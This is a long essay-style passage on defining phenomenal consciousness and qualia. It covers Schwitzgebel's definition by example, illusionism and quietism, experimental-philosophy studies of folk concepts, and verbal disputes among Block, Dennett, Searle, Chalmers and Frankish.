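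We can define a rectangle by breaking the concept into simpler parts, as a flat figure with four straight sides and four right angles. Schwitzgebel doubts that the concept of phenomenal consciousness can be broken down this way. Even if it can, philosophers disagree about what its parts are, so a definition based on one philosopher's analysis assumes what others dispute. For example, if we define qualia as intrinsic and non-representational, Tye can't accept that there are any.

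We can define a heart by its function, as the organ that pumps blood. But philosophers disagree about what phenomenal consciousness does, or whether it does anything. A functional definition would build functionalism into the meaning of the term, and a dualist who thinks experience has no effects would have to reject it.

Synonyms don't help either, because anyone who asks whether "qualia" means something strong or something modest can ask the same about "what-it's-like-ness" or "stream of experience".

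Philosophers had similar trouble with sense-data. As Crane recounts, G. E. Moore tried in 1925 to define the term so that nobody could doubt there were any. He told readers to look at their right hand and pick out the thing they would naturally take to be part of its surface, but might on reflection doubt was part of it. He meant to leave open whether the sense-datum *was* part of the hand. O. K. Bouwsma objected that a reader will have no such doubt unless she already thinks of what she sees as a sense-datum. Crane defends Moore on the grounds that a reader needs only to understand how a philosopher *could* doubt it. The argument continued after Moore's definition, and in 1936 G. A. Paul reported that some people couldn't find any sense-data, while others couldn't understand how anyone doubted that they existed.

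### Definition by example

Schwitzgebel's solution is to give examples. Suppose you tell someone that furniture means tables, chairs, desks, lamps and ottomans, but not pictures, doors, sinks, toys or vacuum cleaners. She will probably realise that a dresser counts and a ballpoint pen doesn't, even though neither of you has an analysis of "furniture". Block, Searle and Chalmers also explain consciousness partly by examples, but Schwitzgebel thinks they give too few examples of what it is *not*. His own include:

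- **Positive examples:** seeing black text on a page, the coloured shapes that appear when you press your palms against your closed eyes, the taste of a drink, a mental image of the Eiffel Tower, "Happy Birthday" sung in your head, sudden fear after a near-accident, a craving for dessert, thinking "what a jerk!", and dreams.
- **Negative examples:** the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fats in your intestines, your knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when you aren't thinking about it, a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45, and an image that someone flashes and masks too quickly for you to see it, even if it later affects what you do.

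Phenomenal consciousness is then "the most folk psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. By "folk psychologically obvious" he means obvious to people thinking about minds in the everyday way. The definition leaves open whether this feature is a certain kind of brain process, which science might later discover.

The definition works only if a single obvious feature fits the examples. Schwitzgebel asks readers to ignore contrived alternatives, such as being conscious within 30 miles of the Earth's surface. He also rules out availability to a global workspace, because scientists had to construct that idea. To avoid building in a theory, he leaves out disputed cases, such as whether you feel your feet in your shoes when you aren't paying attention to them. If a reader thinks of one concept of consciousness that requires attention and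 another that leaves open whether attention is required, Schwitzgebel means the second.

The positive examples must also have something important in common. If they turned out to be a hodgepodge, the definition would fail. Schwitzgebel admits that this is a substantial assumption but doesn't think it is dubious.

Finally, the concept must leave room to wonder how consciousness is related to the brain or to behaviour. He calls this the "wonderfulness condition". It is weaker than it sounds, because people can wonder about a question that reasoning would settle. Someone can wonder where the curve *y* = *x*² − 2*x* + 2 crosses the horizontal axis until she works out that it never does, since *y* is always at least 1. In the same way, people can wonder whether a snail has experiences, even if a good argument would later give them the answer.

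None of this requires experiences to be simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private or non-physical. Schwitzgebel's best guess is that none of these descriptions is true of experiences in general.

### Is the definition too innocent?

Frankish challenged realists to describe a notion of phenomenal consciousness that physicalists can accept and illusionists must deny. He replies that Schwitzgebel has met only half of the challenge. An illusionist can agree that pains, dreams and mental images share a feature that the growth of fingernails lacks, and say that this feature is a property that disposes us to judge that the states have phenomenal character. Schwitzgebel's definition is innocent enough for physicalists to accept, but that is also why it doesn't contradict illusionism. Frankish still thinks the definition is valuable because it gives realists and illusionists a shared, neutral description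 of what a theory of consciousness has to explain.

Schwitzgebel had already objected to identifying the feature with a disposition to judge. That would leave no room to wonder whether a snail has experiences, because a snail presumably makes no judgements about them. He also wonders about fleeting experiences that nobody attends to, and whether the United States might be conscious as a group. His objection is a good one against anyone who *defines* phenomenal consciousness as a disposition to judge. But Frankish is proposing a theory about what the shared feature turns out to be, and Schwitzgebel allows for such discoveries. Frankish therefore seems right that the definition doesn't refute him.

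Jesse Prinz argues more directly from examples to realism. He says we learn words such as "pain" from examples, so if the examples share a physical property, the words refer to that property, and phenomenal properties are real. Frankish answers that people can learn a word from examples and still give it a descriptive meaning. A child in the seventeenth century might have learned "witch" when adults pointed out certain women. Those women existed and may have had something in common, but none of them was a witch, because a witch is supposed to have magical powers.

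Schwitzgebel compares "phenomenal consciousness" to "pink" instead. We can teach someone what "pink" means by showing her cherry blossom, ham and a pink shirt, with some red and orange things for contrast. It would be odd for her to insist on a theory of colour before she agreed that there are pink things. So the disagreement is partly about whether "phenomenal" is more like "pink" or "witch".

Frankish thinks the term is more like "witch" because of how people usually learn it. A teacher asks them to think about how pain feels or coffee smells. She asks where the colour of an after-image is, has them imagine zombies and inverted colours, and tells them that science has shown colours to be "in" us. She may add that phenomenal properties are private and ineffable. Frankish calls this "the phenomenality language game" and doubts that the concept it produces is fully coherent. His description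 fits a lot of philosophy teaching, but Schwitzgebel's definition leaves out nearly everything this teacher says.

### Qualia quietism

Mandik (2016) suggests in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* that philosophers stop using these terms. He thinks the word "phenomenal" means too little for anyone to be under an illusion about it.

Philosophers explain "phenomenal" by saying "qualitative" or "feely", but they use all three words in special senses and explain each only by using the others. "Qualitative" can't just mean "having to do with qualities", because every property is a quality. "Feely" can't have its everyday meaning, because we don't feel the difference between seeing blue and seeing green in the sense that we feel heat or texture.

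A realist can try to escape from the circle by looking inward and saying that she means properties like *that*. She may be wrong that such properties exist, but on her own view she has explained what she means. An illusionist can't do this, because she thinks there are no such properties. She could say that she means whatever realists are talking about, but they may not all be talking about the same thing. Mandik borrows an image from Wittgenstein, in which everyone has a box that only its owner can look into, and everyone calls what is in it a "beetle". The boxes might contain different things, or nothing.

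Balog had asked how we could have a concept of a feel if nothing has ever had one. Mandik asks the more basic question of what the concept is a concept *of*. Before we ask how a drawing came to represent a cow, we should be able to say that it represents a cow and not a horse. He thinks illusionists haven't said what the supposed illusion represents. He calls his own position "qualia quietism" and answers "No comment" when asked what realists affirm and illusionists deny.

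Frankish is sympathetic, but he thinks the language game gives "phenomenal" enough content to make it worth denying that anything is phenomenal. Some of the game's moves are widely known, and children invent some of them for themselves. He also doubts that quietism would do people much good, since they easily fall into dualist ways of thinking and need an explanation of why. He compares the quietist to a psychiatrist in a Bob Newhart sketch whose only advice to a neurotic patient is "Stop it!"

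Mandik's complaint is strong against definitions by synonym but weaker against Schwitzgebel, who uses examples in everyday language. Mandik could reply that the examples explain the word "experience", which he is happy to use, and that "phenomenal" adds nothing to it. But Chalmers also states the hard problem with the word "experience". So dropping the technical terms would not remove the problem, unless Mandik is also right that we can explain "experience" in terms of function.

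### Is "what it is like" ordinary English?

Mandik doubts that the everyday use of Nagel's phrase offers a way out of the circle. Pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, but he sees little evidence that they are attributing a special kind of property to love. As far as he knows, only philosophers turn "what it's like" into "there is something it's like".

Peter Hacker objected to the same step. If you ask a friend what it was like to see her brother again, she may say that it was wonderful. According to Hacker, such questions ask how a person felt about something, such as whether she enjoyed it. Your friend said that the meeting *was* wonderful, not that it was *like* anything, so he thought philosophers had misunderstood the grammar when they concluded that there is something it was like. If he is right about the everyday question, there is usually nothing it is like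 to see a doorknob, because few people have feelings about doorknobs. Paul Snowdon also doubted that Nagel's phrase could define what an experience is.

Jonathan Farrell defends the phrase "what it is like", arguing that philosophers neither introduced this way of talking nor gave it a technical meaning. Daniel Stoljar proposes that when we say what an event is like for someone, we are saying how it affects her, and the context makes clear which kind of effect we mean. A dentist who asks what it is like to have your toothache wants to know how it feels. On this view, Nagel was using the phrase in its ordinary sense, though in an unusual discussion.

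Statements such as "I know what it's like to have a toothache" suggest that Farrell and Stoljar are right about at least some everyday uses. But if the meaning of "what it's like" depends so much on context, the phrase can't define experience by itself. Someone who asks what it is like to be a landlord may want to hear about the paperwork. To show that we mean how things feel, we would again have to give examples, such as toothaches and the taste of coffee.

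### Would everyone pick out the same feature?

Schwitzgebel assumes that his examples bring a single obvious concept to mind for non-philosophers as well as philosophers. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, doubts that there is even an everyday word for that concept. "Consciousness" occurs about 21,000 times in a large collection of American English, but roughly 13,000 of those uses are in academic articles and scientific blogs, and many of the others just mean being awake. In a database of conversations with children and adolescents, Reuter found only one use of such terms, by a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit. The young speakers said "angry" 718 times, "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times.

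People can have a concept without having a word for it, so researchers ask about particular states and look at how people group them. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) asked philosophers and non-philosophers about a simple robot called Jimmy that could pick out coloured objects or avoid a harmful stimulus. Participants rated whether Jimmy saw red or felt pain on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Non-philosophers averaged 5.15 for seeing red but only 2.54 for feeling pain. People with philosophical training averaged 3.48 for seeing red and mostly denied that Jimmy felt pain. If the two states obviously belonged together, non-philosophers should have treated them alike too. Sytsma and Machery concluded that philosophers' concept of subjective experience is not the everyday one.

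Critics replied that a robot might "see red" in the sense that it can tell red from other colours, without having any experience of red. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, therefore asked whether Jimmy *experienced* red, and the average answer was about the same. Chalmers suspects that even this wording makes people think of experience less reliably than "feeling pain" does.

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols thought that people said the robot Jimmy saw the colour because they had no other way to report that it had processed the information. In their own study, participants could choose as many statements as they liked, including that Jimmy "detected green" or "identified the green box". Seven of 25 people (28%) said that Jimmy "saw green", compared with 16 of 28 (57%) who said so of a human called Timmy.

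In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma found these results puzzling because only half of the participants said that Timmy had "detected green", which he obviously had. Sytsma repeated the experiment with blue as the colour and 90 participants, and 42% said that the robot saw blue, compared with 67.5% for the human being. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box" and asked another 100 people, slightly more than half said this about the robot. Both figures for the robot are higher than 28% but fall some way short of the clear "yes" in the original study.

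People's answers about Jimmy also depend on what they believe about robots. Someone could share the philosophers' concept of experience and think that a robot with a camera has visual experiences. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, likewise finds that experiments with robots have limitations. He concludes that ordinary people do have a conception of qualia but think of them as physical.

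Other studies suggest that people's answers depend on what they attend to. According to Reuter, people group dreaming and vivid imagining with feelings such as pain more than they group seeing colours with such feelings. He suggests that they think of colours as part of experience when considering something inward, such as a colourful dream, but not when considering coloured objects. This fits the transparency Harman described, so people's answers about Jimmy may reflect where they think colours are rather than a lack of the concept of experience.

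Reuter and Sytsma asked participants about soldiers who are badly injured but feel nothing until the battle is over. Most (70.2%) said that during the battle such a soldier has pain but doesn't feel it. Most philosophers think that nobody can have a pain without feeling it, and they often say this is common sense. Still, the participants who said the soldier has unfelt pain were distinguishing the pain from the feeling of it, so they seem to have some notion of the feeling.

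### Do people find consciousness hard to explain?

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz asked people recruited online about pain and activity in a particular brain region. In the first three of his four studies, participants rated two statements from 1 to 6, and he counted any rating above 3 as agreement.

| Participants | What they read first | Brain activity fully explains the properties of pain | The feeling of pain is just brain activity |
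|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Findings that link the brain region to pain | 81% | 79% |
| 64 | All, some or none of those findings | 81% | 77% |
| 60 | A text that calls the relation controversial | 47% | 57% |

The 58 people in the first study were about as willing to say these things about pain as to say that water is just H2O and that its chemical composition explains its properties. The second group agreed somewhat more with the statements about water.

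The third group was much less sure. Díaz looked at the reasons given by the 26 people who denied that pain is just brain activity. He counted 15 who thought pain was something more and 15 who thought the science was incomplete, including four who thought both. He warns against relying much on these numbers, because the people who classified the answers often disagreed.

In the fourth study, 119 people also rated statements that pain is different from brain activity and that brain activity can't explain what it is like to feel pain. Díaz combined the answers into one score, on which 41% leaned towards seeing a problem, 48% leaned the other way and 11% were exactly in the middle. People who thought well of the scientific findings were less likely to see a problem. Díaz found no reliable connection between seeing a problem and how reflective people were or how much attention they paid to their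 feelings. He concludes that people see a problem because they doubt the science, not because of anything about consciousness.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Someone who thinks that no brain research could explain pain has a good reason to call the research incomplete, so her doubts about the science may result from the problem she sees. Díaz tried to rule this out by measuring attention to feelings, but his measure used statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which are a poor test of how well people know their own experience.

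It is also unclear what participants meant by "explain". On average, participants in the fourth study leaned slightly towards agreeing both that brain activity fully explains pain (4.24 on a scale from 1 to 7) and that it can't explain what pain is like (4.33). Díaz acknowledges that "fully explains" may not capture the kind of explanation philosophers have in mind.

Other results are just as hard to interpret. Sytsma and Ozdemir point out that even in Gottlieb and Lombrozo's study, which Chalmers cites, participants on average thought science could explain nearly every phenomenon they were asked about. In another study, Sytsma and Melissa Snater asked people to imagine an exact physical duplicate of themselves and rate whether it would feel pain when injured. The average rating was only 4.25 out of 7, although a physicalist should say it certainly would. Reuter sees this as quite strong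 evidence that people are intuitive dualists. He adds that nobody asked the same participants about the duplicate's physical features, so we can't tell how much of the doubt was about pain in particular.

Díaz's results count against the assumption that nearly everyone finds consciousness mysterious, but they are not a problem for Schwitzgebel's definition. A person could pick out the feature Schwitzgebel has in mind and still think neuroscience has already explained it. To test the definition, researchers could give people his positive and negative examples without using the word "conscious", and see whether they sort new cases the same way.

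## How different definitions keep the sides from engaging

Most of the arguments about qualia began long before Schwitzgebel offered his definition by example, and people on both sides had already accepted or rejected "qualia exist" in different senses. The table shows whether each of the five philosophers would probably accept that sentence in each of the four senses Tye distinguishes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A question mark means that the answer is doubtful or inferred from the philosopher's other views.

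| | Felt qualities we notice on introspection | Properties of a non-physical inner picture | Intrinsic, non-representational properties of experience | Intrinsic properties that are also ineffable, non-physical and known without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | Yes | No? | Yes? | No |
| Block | Yes | No | Yes? | No |
| Chalmers | Yes | No? | No? | No? |
| Dennett | Yes? | No | No | No |
| Frankish | No? | No | No | No |

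Dennett and Frankish are the hard cases in the first column. Dennett agrees that orange juice tastes sweet to people, though he won't call the taste a quale. In *Get Real* (1994), a reply to his critics, he asks what believers in phenomenal consciousness would say about a robot that sees as well as we do. He says he is on their side if they would call it phenomenally conscious for that reason alone, but many of them would not. Frankish says that people have conscious experiences but denies that these have phenomenal character, so his answer depends on what "felt" means.

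None of the five defends an inner picture, although for Nagel and Chalmers this is an inference from what they say elsewhere. The third column is doubtful because neither Nagel nor Block, whom Tye lists there, quite fits. Nagel never says that two experiences could represent the same thing and feel different. Block does say this, but leaves open whether qualia are intrinsic. Chalmers accepts a version of the view that phenomenal character is representational.

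In the last column, a philosopher who rejects even one requirement gets a "no", and both Nagel and Block deny that we are infallible about our experiences. Chalmers comes closest to a "yes", since in *Response to Searle* (1997), a letter to The New York Review of Books, he defends the claim that consciousness is nonphysical. But his definition of qualia doesn't require any of the properties in that column.

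The five philosophers disagree even though no column has a firm "yes" opposite a firm "no". Nagel and Dennett, for example, could both say "yes" in the first column and still disagree about whether anything is left to explain once we know what the brain does.

### Banning the word

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about words. He starts with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people have separated the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

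Few words have two such tidy definitions, so Chalmers suggests a test that doesn't need them:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
3. If there is one, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

The one exception is a dispute like the one two people might have if they agreed about everything mice do and everything in their brains, but disagreed about whether mice are conscious. If we ban "conscious", they will argue about whether mice have experiences, and if we ban that, about whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. When they run out of words, Chalmers doesn't conclude that they were arguing about nothing, because he thinks they have reached "bedrock", a concept so basic that no other words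 can clarify the dispute. He suggests that the moral "ought" is another such concept.

He warns that people can rarely make this excuse. If two people agree on every other fact about a vehicle but not on whether it is a car, they disagree only about the word. Dennett thought the same was true of consciousness, and that once we have answered the questions about function, no real question about it remains. Chalmers acknowledges that his opponents would reject his claim about bedrock. The test therefore works best when the two sides can state their remaining disagreement without any words for experience.

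### Dennett and Block without "qualia"

Much of the apparent contradiction between Dennett and Block disappears if neither uses the word "qualia". Dennett can say that no property of experience is ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible. Block need not object, because he thinks that science can investigate the properties he calls qualia and that we can be wrong about them.

Dennett had a reason to keep attacking the strong notion anyway. In *Get Real*, he complains that people with "unrecognized allegiances" disown the strong notion as soon as someone raises a good objection, retreat to a modest one, and later rely on something only the strong notion could provide. This may well happen, but to use this against Block, Dennett would need to show where Block does it.

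One disagreement clearly remains under the ban. Block's patient G.K. denied seeing a face while the part of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported one. Block thinks that even if we knew everything this activity did and failed to do in the rest of G.K.'s brain, we might still have something to find out about him, but Dennett thought we would not.

If someone asks Block what is left to find out, however, he has to say "whether G.K. experienced the face", which brings back the vocabulary that the test was meant to avoid. Dennett would conclude from this that nothing is left to find out. Chalmers would say that "experienced" can't be defined in more basic terms. The test removes the argument about infallible and ineffable properties, but it can't show which of these two answers is right.

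In the abstract of *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), Block says that functionalists identify consciousness with a role, while physicalists identify it with whatever carries out that role. A functionalist will want to know which contents are available throughout the brain. Someone who agrees with Block will also want to know which biological process makes them available, and could accept all of the functionalist's findings without thinking that they answer that question.

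### Frankish and Chalmers without "qualia"

Chalmers also describes *verbal agreement*, in which two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. He and Frankish, for example, both say that people have conscious experiences and feel pain. Frankish means that people react in certain patterns, whereas Chalmers means that pain hurts in a way that no pattern of reaction explains.

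Chalmers recommends separating the two meanings by adding numbers to the disputed word. Here, "experience-1" can mean the whole pattern of reactions that Frankish describes, and "experience-2" can mean whatever is left to explain once we have explained every reaction, including what people say and believe about their own minds. Both philosophers accept that experience-1 exists, and Chalmers calls something close to it "awareness", but they disagree about whether experience-2 exists.

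Without the word "qualia", Chalmers and Frankish would still have more to argue about than Block and Dennett, because Chalmers draws conclusions about the rest of the world. He thinks a complete science may need basic laws that physics doesn't contain, and Frankish rejects this.

Frankish's disagreement with other physicalists may be more verbal. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, argue that illusionists and physicalists such as Balog agree about everything that exists and disagree only about how to make the word "conscious" more precise. They compare two episodes in the history of science. Physicists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, and when they found that no fluid flows from hot things to cold ones, they said caloric doesn't exist. Astronomers once thought stars were fixed in celestial spheres, and when they gave up the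 spheres, they still said stars exist.

Brown and Papineau think that either group could have chosen differently. Everyone had assumed that caloric was a fluid, so nobody had needed to decide whether being a fluid was part of what "caloric" meant. Similarly, they say, our past use of "conscious" doesn't settle whether a conscious state must have features that no physical state could have. Illusionists assume that it must, and so deny that consciousness exists, while their opponents assume that it need not, and identify consciousness with something physical.

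Balog would hardly accept this, because she thinks that when she says her pain hurts, she is stating something she knows rather than choosing a convenient way to use a word. But if she and Frankish both believe that a complete description of the brain leaves out no facts, she should be able to name a fact about the brain that he denies, and it is hard to see what that would be. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* cautions that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to state their views carefully. Brown and Papineau at least explain how careful people could end up in a merely verbal debate.

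### "What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?"

A 1994 exchange between Block and Dennett shows this problem. Dennett had claimed that human consciousness is largely a product of culture that runs on the brain much as software runs on a computer. In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block goes through the meanings of "consciousness" one at a time, looking for one that makes this claim both true and interesting.

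Block thinks Dennett's claim that consciousness is a cultural invention is obviously false if Dennett means experience. Culture affects how things look and sound to us, but it also affects the shape of our feet, which differ between people who wear narrow high heels and people who go barefoot, and feet are not a cultural invention. If Dennett means access to information, dogs have that too. If he means being able to think about oneself at all, chimpanzees seem able to do so, since they try to wipe off a spot of paint when they see it on their own foreheads in a mirror.

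Block finds Dennett's claim true on only one reading, which is that people may need culture to think of themselves as having a single, undivided self. He considers this banal, because people also need culture to think of themselves as the chairman of a department. Block suspects that Dennett switches between these meanings without noticing, as Aristotle used one notion of velocity sometimes for average speed and sometimes for speed at an instant.

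Dennett replied in *Get Real* that Block had missed the reading he intended. He denies that people are born with the kind of access that matters. A child who learns a language and starts talking to herself may connect parts of her brain that did not influence each other before. He contrasts her with a snake, which strikes a mouse by sight or by sensing heat, follows it by smell and finds its head by touch. Even a python that already holds the mouse in its coils searches for it by smell. Dennett thinks consciousness consists largely in the integration that the snake lacks, and that people acquire it partly from culture.

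Block and Dennett therefore locate the mistake at different steps. Block thinks Dennett goes wrong when he moves from one meaning of "consciousness" to another. Dennett thinks Block goes wrong earlier, when he separates experience from access and assumes that experience could stay the same however much access changed. Dennett calls this assumption "the primary source of our miscommunication". He thinks an account of how some contents come to influence the rest of the brain is an account of experience, while Block thinks it is about something else.

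Block and Dennett do engage on one point. Block says that his objection works even if experience is only a type of access, because access is a biological fact about people. Dennett answers with a hypothesis about infants' brains, which scientists could investigate. Block cites Eleanor Rosch's studies of the Dani of New Guinea, who have only two colour words but remember colours in many of the same ways as English speakers. The studies are good evidence that colour vision doesn't depend on having many colour words, but they don't count for much against Dennett, because he was talking about what *any* human culture provides, and the Dani have a culture and a language.

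Block and Dennett make no progress on whether infants feel anything. Block says we shouldn't take seriously the idea that each of us would have been a zombie without culture. Dennett imagines people who each grow up entirely alone, with no mother and no language, and says it isn't obvious there would be anything it is like to be them.

### Searle's pinch

John Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, accuses Dennett of leaving out consciousness itself, and compares the result to *Hamlet* without the prince. He asks readers to pinch the skin of their left forearm. He says that signals then travel from the skin to the brain, the reader feels a pain, and she becomes disposed to behave in certain ways, such as saying "yes" if someone asks whether she felt anything. Searle thinks a theory of consciousness has to explain the pain, and that Dennett accepts only the signals and the dispositions.

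Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he was attacking exactly the conviction Searle wanted readers to share. This is the conviction that we know what we are talking about when we refer to "that feeling", which comes between the pinch and the reaction. For Dennett, a theory has to explain why people are so sure of this but doesn't have to assume they are right.

Searle answered in the same issue that Dennett's objective science of consciousness "changes the subject". He describes it as an account of external behaviour, which is unfair, because Dennett also wanted to explain what happens in the brain and what people believe about their own minds. But Searle fairly objects that Dennett writes as if nobody could study subjective feelings scientifically, when neurologists use objective methods to explain and treat pain all the time. It can be an objective fact that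 a patient's back hurts, even though the pain exists only for the patient.

Searle and Dennett each argue from a description of the data that the other rejects. Searle starts with the feeling of the pinch, so for him a theory that denies the feeling fails before anyone tests it. Dennett starts with people's belief that there is such a feeling, so he thinks Searle has assumed what he needs to prove. Neither another pinch nor another experiment would give either of them a reason to change his starting point.

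### One theory, two verdicts

Different definitions affect how people judge scientific theories. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed that consciousness arises when maps in different parts of the brain signal back and forth. On his theory, the brain also needs memory, a way to value some stimuli over others, and a way to tell the organism apart from its surroundings. In a review, Searle calls this the most thorough attempt he has seen, but objects that a brain could have all of these features and still be unconscious. Dennett replies that Edelman's theory *is* about consciousness, though not about "Searle's brand", and that no scientific theory could be about that.

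Dennett and Searle don't disagree here about whether the brain works as Edelman says. Even if experiments confirmed every detail of the signalling he describes, Dennett could say that scientists had explained part of consciousness, and Searle could say that they still hadn't explained why any of it feels like something.

Some researchers now describe their own field in similar terms. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is an attempt to work out, from features of experience, what a physical system must be like to have them. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues present the controversy over the theory as a clash between two paradigms. They call their own "consciousness-first" because it starts from consciousness, which is subjective, and tries to account for it in objective, testable terms. They call the dominant alternative "computational-functionalist".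 A theory of why experience has the structure it has would not explain which computations make information available to the rest of the brain, and the reverse is also true.

Their opponents reject the theory for a different reason. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, with Dennett among the listed authors, argue that its core claims can't be tested even in principle. Tononi's side can't answer this just by pointing out that the theory starts from experience, since a theory could start there and still make testable claims.

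Other scientists think the main theories do aim to explain the same thing. Mudrik (2025) says they are all about the mechanisms of phenomenal experience. Many address how processes that come with an experience differ from those that don't. Some also address what makes one experience different from another, such as why seeing turquoise differs from seeing brown. Mudrik says researchers have dealt with this question less thoroughly so far, although it is the one the word "qualia" most naturally suggests.

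### What 2020's survey counted

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers which views they accept or lean towards. On consciousness, about 33% chose functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% the identity theory (on which experiences are brain states), 7.5% panpsychism (on which experience is found throughout nature) and 4.5% eliminativism. About 37% said zombies are conceivable but not possible, 24% that they are possible and 16% that they are inconceivable. The rest gave other answers or were undecided.

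The 4.5% figure doesn't measure the share of philosophers who deny qualia. Frankish could choose "eliminativism" because he denies that anything has phenomenal character, or "functionalism" because he identifies conscious experience with a set of functions. Dennett could also have chosen either. The functionalists may also include people who think pains really do have a felt quality and that this quality is a functional property. They would disagree with Frankish about whether felt qualities are real, but the survey could put them in the same group as him.

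The figures on zombies are just as hard to interpret. The largest group could include physicalists who accept Loar's argument and people like Nagel who reject materialism but think our concepts may mislead us about what is possible. Frankish's answer would depend on the definition. If a zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that lacks phenomenal character, on his view zombies are possible and actually exist, because no person has phenomenal character. Zombies are impossible if the term means a duplicate that lacks conscious experience in his functional sense, because anything that shares all of a person's functions also has that kind of experience.
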